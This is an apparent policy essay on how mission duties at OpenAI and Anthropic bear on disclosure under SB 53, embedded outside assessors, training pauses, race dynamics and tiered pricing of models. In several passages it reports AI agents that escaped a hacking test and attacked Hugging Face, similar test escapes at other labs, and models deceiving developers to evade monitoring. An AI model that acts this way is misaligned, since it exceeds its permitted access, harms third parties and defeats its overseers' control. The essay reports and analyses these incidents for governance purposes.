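The two state attorneys general enforce the American laws, and the European Commission enforces the EU's. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the EU's safety duties. Companies that sign it send the Commission their full safety frameworks and model reports, and publish shortened versions only where that helps to manage the risks. The training-data summary is always public. It describes the developer's main kinds of sources and lists the websites that supplied the most material, but it does not have to identify individual books or articles.

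SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as well as anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports do not reach the public, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. California's emergency services office will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

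It isn't clear that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under SB 53. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, which this one did not. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring or controls, but only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents misbehaved during a test of their hacking skills. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply because the test was designed to elicit hacking and not escape, or that the distinction is too fine to matter. The public would not know if OpenAI had filed a report.

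The date of discovery also matters, because the 15 days start then. If OpenAI discovered the problem in mid-July, its public statement was well within the limit. If discovery was on 27 June, when staff linked the suspicious activity to the test, the limit expired on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face spoke. A company that investigates early warnings slowly therefore gets more time to report them. A mission duty could help by giving directors a reason to find out things they would rather not know, though it apparently didn't help at OpenAI.

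### Do penalties make labs promise less?

SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and penalizes developers that violate theirs. OpenAI already had such a policy, the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. On 28 May 2026 it published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain compares the two and calls the new one "watered-down".

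| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges threats and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to that group |
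| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely left out |

OpenAI cannot break a promise that it may seek input. This is the kind of sentence one would expect from a lawyer who has read the penalty clause. The last row is more important, because the models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. The promises that most obviously applied to them were in the document that SB 53 may not enforce. (The statute does require a framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, so OpenAI's narrow scope may not protect it completely.)

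The timing fits the idea that penalties discourage labs from making promises. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own policy. OpenAI disputed the claim, and less than four months later it had a narrower policy for legal purposes. But companies usually write compliance documents narrowly, and this one also had to satisfy European rules. OpenAI also kept the broader framework.

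The $1 million fine is unlikely to have worried the labs. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, and OpenAI is a business of similar scale. An official finding that a company broke its safety promises would do more damage, as would the internal emails that a lawsuit can expose. Europe's maximum fine is much larger. At 3% of revenue, it would be about $1 billion on revenue like Anthropic's in the first nine months of 2026.

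OpenAI has faced accusations and a lawsuit despite making shorter promises. In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had again failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, with its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the claim as a possible breach of SB 53. Bonta's suit goes further and alleges that OpenAI's general assurances about safety were misleading, whichever document they appeared in. If he wins, labs will have a reason to promise less in all their public statements.

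A lawmaker could avoid this by setting the minimum content of a framework, so that a lab gains nothing by writing a vague one. OpenAI has moved partly in that direction. *OpenAI Report Card* says that after the incident the company wrote to California's governor to ask for a stronger SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits, but objects that the company's own reforms remain voluntary. OpenAI could sincerely want a stronger law while keeping its own reforms voluntary, because a lab that binds only itself may fall behind rivals that a law would also bind.

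Writing a safety policy is presumably a safety decision, so under OpenAI's mission clause the directors are not allowed to weigh the stockholders' interest in avoiding fines. If they approved the narrower text to limit liability, they arguably broke the company's charter. But they could argue that a short list of promises the company will certainly keep serves the public better than a long one. Without a record of their reasons, nobody can tell whether they meant to limit liability or to serve the public.

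### What selling shares brings out

Securities law compels disclosure far more forcefully than SB 53 does. Under the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits something material, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's November offering raised about $93.5 billion, so a misstatement that cost buyers 1% of what they paid could lead to claims of about $935 million.

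Within a few weeks, pressure from investors led Anthropic to publish more about its finances and governance than its mission had in the company's whole history. Its filings set out what it spends on computing, what it owes suppliers for years ahead, who holds which votes, and what its trustees cannot do. Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation for five years without publishing comparable accounts, because nothing in that legal form required it to.

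A prospectus is written for investors, so it covers a danger to the public only when that danger could cost investors money. The attackers who targeted Hugging Face, for example, reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's summary of Hugging Face's own statement. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the cost of damage on that scale would probably be too small to interest investors, but the public had a strong interest in the attack as a warning. Risk sections also tend to list every conceivable danger, because omitting one creates liability, and a reader can't easily tell which dangers most worry the company's staff.

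OpenAI has not yet had to publish even this much. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company's June filing was confidential. US rules allow a company to keep such a draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, and OpenAI has since postponed the listing. OpenAI, which has the stricter mission duty on safety, therefore publishes less about its finances and contracts than the lab that has sold shares.

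A stock market listing can also make a lab more secretive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations over what outside assessors may publish, in which warning the world about dangerous AI conflicted with protecting the trade secrets of companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

### Outside assessors

An assessor can read material that a lab will not publish and tell the public what conclusions it supports. When the current assessment programmes began, nobody could compel a lab to admit an assessor. Anthropic and OpenAI both connect their programmes with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said in early December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the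 end of the month.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some safety information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as facts about computing and training. Anthropic has therefore given six METR employees the same kind of access that its own staff have. They work in its offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools.

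OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Three of the assessors have described their terms, which differ in important ways.

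| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Team and time | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| What the lab can hold back | Non-public information, but not METR's conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information; any result about an internal-only model | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
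| What the assessor can reveal about gaps | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | What access it asked for and did not get, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions limit its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious loss to the public. Transluce will study at least one such model, but it could not publish the result if it found the sort of behaviour that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's other assessors may fill part of the gap. Apollo intends to report on models in internal use, and METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

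OpenAI's mission structure makes a difference here, if only inside the company. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and it can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. SSC members must ignore stockholders' interests when they decide safety matters, so they could not properly suppress a finding because it is embarrassing. It is unclear whether they would overrule the company's executives to get one published.

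In its first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

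Readers of the report have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is still a gain because METR does not sell Claude. The same work also revealed a small but telling difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

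Anthropic's public statement was true according to the company's own best estimate. But "not yet two" and "about two, and possibly more" would give a worried reader different impressions, and nobody could have compared them if an outsider had not read both versions. The company's mission did not prevent it from choosing the more reassuring wording, though the mission may have contributed to the decision to let METR in.

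In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that assessors would pass secrets to competitors. One idea was to have lab employees watch the assessors as they worked. The fear is reasonable, since METR now works inside both companies, but the facts a lab considers most valuable are often the ones an assessor needs to explain a risk.

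Reactions to OpenAI's pilot were mixed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. That is also the main weakness of both programmes, because a lab that can choose its assessors and set their access can end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable.

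### Employees

Staff know about risks before anyone else, and in the Hugging Face case they knew about the first signs two months before the attack. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the statute to the attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The statute's list of recipients does not include journalists, the general public or outside assessors.

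That last omission became important on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

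The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose work includes briefing an assessor can still hand over a document he was not supposed to share, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Outsiders can't tell what happened without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the policy allowed. The answer may make little difference to the flow of information, because employees who remain at OpenAI can't be sure either, and a cautious one will say less to METR in both cases.

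The terms of OpenAI's assessments add to that caution. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable, since a casual remark may be wrong, but it also means that an employee's warning can stay inside the company if no document supports it. A stronger mission duty would not obviously change this, because it binds directors, while managers usually decide what staff may say and who has broken a confidentiality policy. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

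## Would stronger mission duties slow development?

Employees who warn of a danger usually want time to deal with it. The second claim is that mission duties give them that time and so slow a lab down. Some people make this claim as an objection, and others hope it is true. It covers three delays with different causes.

| What comes later | What happens in the meantime | How a mission duty could cause it |
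|---|---|---|
| The release of a finished model | Customers wait, but staff can use the model and work on its successor | A mission body or a cautious board holds the model back |
| A training run | The model itself arrives later, though other research can continue | Directors or executives postpone the run because they think it unsafe |
| New computing power | The lab has fewer chips for every later model | Investors pay less for shares in a company that may put them second |

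Delayed training and paused releases are easy to mix up. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the company as pausing the release of its latest model. Anthropic had also paused some releases, but it decided that separately and for a different reason.

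OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the legal power to halt a release, but it is unclear whether it can stop a training run. At Anthropic, only the executives or the board can order a delay.

Reporting on risks costs far less than holding a model back. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff in the first half of 2026, and NPR counts 5,300 employees, so each one costs roughly $1.2 million a year. If we assume 20 of them did nothing but write safety reports, they would cost $24 million a year, which Anthropic takes in in about three hours. Reporting delays a model's release only when someone with the power to stop the release is waiting for the report.

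### Releases that OpenAI's safety committee delayed

This happened at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "many other times" the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed a model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

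The testimony is good evidence that a mission body can postpone a release, but poor evidence of how long such delays last, since OpenAI has not said which models were late or by how much. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays that management doesn't mind. An internal review team at an ordinary company could also get a few extra days to finish a test. Unlike the SSC, it could not overrule the chief executive, but Kolter described no case in which the SSC had needed to do so.

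### The Astra pauses

OpenAI also delayed training in the summer of 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from tests in early August that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was preparing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework then required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

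On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and that its largest run was still on hold, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (史, 2026). The run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

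OpenAI gave safety reasons for all this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Sam Altman attributed the decision to a series of research findings, not a single event. He said the findings showed some misalignment while capabilities rose faster than expected.

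It is less clear that the mission duty had much to do with the slowdown. Any company whose software had just broken into another business might stop to check its systems, even if only because its lawyers advised it. Not For Private Gain found little sign that the SSC took part in the company's safety decisions that summer. The framework that required the slowdown is company policy, and Google has a similar policy but no mission duty.

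Comparing companies gives the claim more support. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Johnson lists Google and Meta, which have no mission duties, among the companies whose models escaped from tests that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have such duties, announced pauses before either of them had announced one. But OpenAI's incident was the most serious, and Google or Meta may have paused without announcing it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares at the time, which gave them a commercial reason to look careful.

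Employees may have mattered more than directors. Before the pauses became public, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. If they are right, a mission slows a lab partly by attracting staff who believe in it, and changing the company's charter would not necessarily attract such staff.

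The pauses do not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. Mowshowitz says the quality of Astra was one reason Anthropic had a weak third quarter.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay on 30 November, saying the company had moved pretraining of its next model (the long first stage in which it learns from text) from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

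Anthropic stopped general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested and strengthened its controls. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after dozens had moved.

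Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compares the delay with a waiting period during which a lab may not use a new model to help build better ones. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days.

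| Measure | Median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |

Delaying a training run by six weeks slows development by a few days because research continues in the meantime. Staff keep finding better training methods, which they can use when the run starts. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. These estimates come from a simulation with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that the lab always observes them, which Anthropic has not promised to do.

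This decision comes closer than OpenAI's to the evidence the claim needs, because Amodei cited the company's own safety standards and no accident forced the decision. But he made it as chief executive and did not say that the trust or the board's public duty had required it. The timing also suited Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and that a coalition had just declared the company unsafe.

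### A promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's safety framework used to commit the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, even if its rivals carried on. The company dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic has since explained why it sees little point in pausing alone. In a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), it said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider deliberation that is missing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wanted the other leading labs to join any pause, with a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

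In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators. It left limits on the speed of progress to coordination between companies and governments. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October registration statement, where, in his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not pace the frontier alone, that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

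A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run. The two positions are compatible if the company is willing to wait when it can manage the delay but will not commit to waiting in advance. Its duty as a public benefit corporation allowed it to make the original promise, withdraw it, and then delay. A stronger duty might have made the promise harder to withdraw, but OpenAI, which has a stricter duty, still left a similar promise out of the framework it wrote for regulators.

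### What six weeks costs

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, an early figure slightly below the final one. Assume that a new model would add 10% to revenue. If Anthropic holds it back for six of the quarter's thirteen weeks, it forgoes

0.10 × $16.8 billion × 6/13 ≈ $0.8 billion.

The 10% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed addition to revenue | 2 weeks late | 6 weeks late | 13 weeks late |
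|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 20% | $0.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.4 billion |

The loss in profit would be smaller than the loss in revenue, because Anthropic would not have to pay for the chips to serve the extra customers. Some of the revenue might also be delayed rather than lost. If a rival's next release will make the model obsolete on a certain date, Anthropic loses six weeks of revenue permanently. But if the delay also pushes back Anthropic's later models, the company mostly gets the same money six weeks late.

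Losing customers could cost Anthropic more than the delay itself. If the delay drove away customers worth 2% of revenue for a year (also an assumption), Anthropic would lose another $1.3 billion. In September, Nolan described both labs as trying to appear careful without slowing so much that customers would leave. Still, the delay's $0.8 billion cost is less than 1% of the $119.5 billion that Anthropic had just raised. A lab in that position can afford a six-week delay, but probably not a two-year one.

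### Do investors pay less for a mission?

A mission could slow a lab, even if nobody chose to delay development, if it deterred the investors who pay for the chips. OpenAI made this argument for its restructuring in December 2024, when it wrote that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares with fewer unusual terms. SoftBank's insistence on lifting the cap on returns is consistent with that argument.

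However, the cap is separate from the mission. The 2025 settlement removed the cap and left the Foundation in control, and the company's value kept rising. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, up from about $130 billion eleven months earlier. If the Foundation still held about 26%, the whole company was worth roughly $770 billion. Investors evidently accepted that a committee could halt a release without regard to their interests, as long as they could keep the profits.

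The investors in Anthropic's record listing also accepted a mission structure. Nobody can observe what they would have paid for the same company without a trust. If the mission lowered the price by a tenth, Anthropic missed out on about $10 billion, around 1% of what it has committed to spend, mostly on computing. That would hardly slow the company, especially given the cash it already held.

Investors may accept a high share price because they don't expect the mission to cost them anything, rather than because they are happy to pay for caution. NPR reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, could dissolve Anthropic's trust, and that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. An investor could reasonably bet that the founders would stop trustees from seriously reducing the company's value.

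Roberto Tallarita had warned that the share price would react if safety decisions hurt Anthropic's earnings. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to ABC News. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption with AI, and investors may have bought shares because they thought the company was further ahead than they had realised. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, only that any worry about it was outweighed by something else.

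The argument about capital applies much more strongly to a pure nonprofit, which could not fund a frontier model from donations today. Turning OpenAI or Anthropic into a charity would slow that lab far more than any committee has, though its staff and customers would probably move to a competitor.

### What rivals do in the meantime

If the leading lab waits, it delays the frontier only until the next lab catches up. If the leader is ten weeks ahead and waits six, everyone gets the new capability six weeks later. If it is only two weeks ahead, the same wait delays the capability by two weeks and the leader loses its place. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a joint pause by American labs would stop delaying the frontier after about a year.

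Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can change what its rivals do. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, since a lab can also set an example from second place.

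Openness can make the race between AI labs worse. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing methods and code would probably speed up progress and bring competitors closer together, leaving the leader less room to pause for safety work near the end of development. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals. A mission duty that led a lab to publish its training methods might therefore speed up its rivals while slowing the lab down.

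*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of the race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing.

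Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the follower can overtake only by choosing slightly less care than s − Δ, which gives it a score of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore cut corners and overtake when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader can be only as careful as Δ/e without provoking this, where Δ is its lead and e is how strongly the follower wants to avoid losing. If the lead is 0.2 and the follower can't bear to lose (e = 1), the limit is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead, the limit rises to 0.5 when e is 0.4, and the leader can be completely careful when e is 0.2 or less.

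The formula does not include the leader's own enmity, so in this model a duty that makes the leading lab care less about winning does not let it be any safer, while the same duty on its closest rival does. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take risks. Real labs release many AI models and can recover from losing one round, so they have less reason to take risks than teams competing for a single prize. Still, the model explains why Anthropic asks for a pause that binds everyone.

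Labs cannot easily arrange such a pause themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law. Amodei wrote in a September essay that some forms of coordination would need government support. OpenAI argued in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also wants outsiders to decide, partly because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed slowing it down. Altman accepts some responsibility to act alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI has "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and will do so again, and reports his view that a race does not justify rash decisions.

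### When caution saves time

A cautious lab may also finish sooner than a careless one. In late June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Stopping it would have interrupted one set of evaluations. They didn't, and the company later stopped some of its most important training for weeks. Yang quotes Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying in August that things were still far from back to normal.

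Some of the burden continues after training restarts. 史 reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI might have needed the monitoring anyway, so the accident may not be the only reason for it. But planning could have shortened the pause. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to set out safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, and was still improvising them when Astra reached it.

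This is a commercial argument for caution, and an ordinary company could act on it too. It also depends on directors with a mission being better at preventing accidents, but OpenAI's mission-only rule did not prevent this one.

### When the mission itself asks for a delay

People who take the labs' stated purposes seriously may not object if stronger mission duties slow development, because a delay could serve those purposes. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time to work on alignment. He adds that this was not true in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

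The same mission also gives reasons to hurry. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so he rejects a complete stop. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants AI companies to pause their research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. A duty to put humanity first would therefore require directors who agreed with Lifland to stop research now, but would allow directors who agreed with Amodei to keep going and wait a few weeks at a time.

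## Why access to AI models comes in tiers

When a lab holds back a model, it usually still gives some people access. OpenAI's staff were testing Astra in early August 2026. On 3 September the company offered it to customers in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity partners, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Subscribers to most paid plans got it over the following days, but people on the free plan did not. The third claim about labs that combine a mission with investors' money is that the pursuit of revenue produces these tiers of access.

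Labs sort users into tiers on four grounds. The most familiar is price. Users who pay more get a better model, higher limits or faster answers. A lab can also require verified trust, checking who customers are and what they want the model for. Sometimes it waits for government approval before serving a customer, and it can keep a model for use only inside the lab. Only price tiers obviously make money. The other three turn paying customers away, at least for a while, so they are harder to explain by commercial incentives.

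### Plans and prices

ChatGPT's consumer plans show how finely a lab can divide its users. The prices below come from CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* (2026), and the models from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Plan | US price per month | Model in ordinary chat, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra for a limited number of messages |
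| Pro 500 | $500 | The same, plus a much faster Astra for work and coding tasks |

Luna, Sol and Astra are levels of capability, from lowest to highest. In June, when Sol was the flagship, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol, Luna and an intermediate level called Terra as "durable capability tiers". By November, Astra was the top level and the new GPT-6.2 Sol was the model for everyday use, as Rojas (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

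In September, free users had unlimited everyday text chats, with separate limits on file uploads, images, voice and data analysis, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*. Paying mostly gets users a stronger model. The $100 plan that month allowed 50 messages a week to the top models, and the $200 plan allowed 200 a week to Astra alone.

Anthropic includes its strongest general model, Fable 5.2, only in its paid plans. Programmers using the API pay $8 per million tokens they send and $40 per million they receive, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For twice the price, they can get answers up to 2.5 times as fast.

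### Why a seller makes a weaker version

Some of these differences come from cost. A smaller model needs less computing for each answer, so a lab can afford to give it away. But a seller may have reason to offer a weaker version even when the full one would cost no more to supply. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian called this versioning in the late 1990s. A seller usually doesn't know how much each customer would pay. If it offers versions that differ in speed, features or annoyance, the customers who care most about quality will show they are willing to pay more by picking the expensive one.

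*Damaged Goods* (1996), by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, examines an extreme form of this, in which a manufacturer does extra work to make a product worse. IBM, for example, sold a cheaper laser printer that was almost identical to its standard one but printed half as fast because IBM had programmed it to wait.

Suppose a lab has 100 possible customers and can serve them at no cost. Professionals value the full model at 200 and a limited one at 40. Casual users value the full model at 30 and the limited one at 20.

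If 10 of the 100 are professionals and the lab sells only the full model, its best price is 30. Everyone buys, and it earns 3,000. (At a price of 200, only the professionals would buy, and it would earn 2,000.) If it adds the limited model, it can sell that to casual users for 20. Professionals could buy it too, and they would be 20 better off, since it is worth 40 to them. The full model has to leave them at least as well off, so the lab can charge no more than 200 − 20 = 180 for it. It then earns

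90 × 20 + 10 × 180 = 3,600.

Casual users now have a model worth 20 to them instead of 30. They pay 10 less, so they are no worse off, but 900 of value is lost and each professional pays 150 more.

With 20 professionals, tiers instead help casual users. A lab with one version would charge 200, earn 20 × 200 = 4,000 and shut out all 80 casual users. With two versions, it charges casual users 20 for the limited model and professionals 180 for the full one, earning 80 × 20 + 20 × 180 = 5,200. Casual users gain access, and each professional saves 20. This is an example of Deneckere and McAfee's result that a damaged product can leave everybody at least as well off.

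| Professionals among 100 customers | Best revenue with one version | Revenue with two versions | What casual users get if the lab chooses the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 | 2,800 | The full model |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,600 | The limited model instead of the full one |
| 20 | 4,000 | 5,200 | The limited model instead of nothing |
| 60 | 12,000 | 11,600 | Nothing |

People who disagree about tiers often assume different alternatives. Critics imagine that without tiers everyone would get the best model cheaply, while defenders imagine that only companies could afford it. The defenders are probably closer to the truth about Anthropic, because if it had to set a single price, it would probably choose one that suits the programmers and companies who provide most of its revenue.

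The example also suggests looking in real plans for restrictions that separate customers without saving the lab much money. Two of OpenAI's rules look like such restrictions. In September, Plus subscribers could use Astra for work tasks and coding, but Notebookcheck reported that they needed a Pro plan, at five times the price or more, to use it in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains that Pro 500 subscribers who use up their monthly allowance of Ultrafast, the quick version of Astra, can buy more at six times the standard rate. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plans can't buy Ultrafast use at all.

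A customer willing to pay six times the standard rate would presumably cover the cost, so the second rule looks like a way to sell $500 subscriptions. Scarcity could also explain the rule. When OpenAI announced a very fast version of Sol in June, it limited access to selected customers while it expanded capacity. A lab with few fast chips may prefer a small number of subscribers whose demand it can predict. Outsiders would need to know how busy those chips are to tell which explanation is right.

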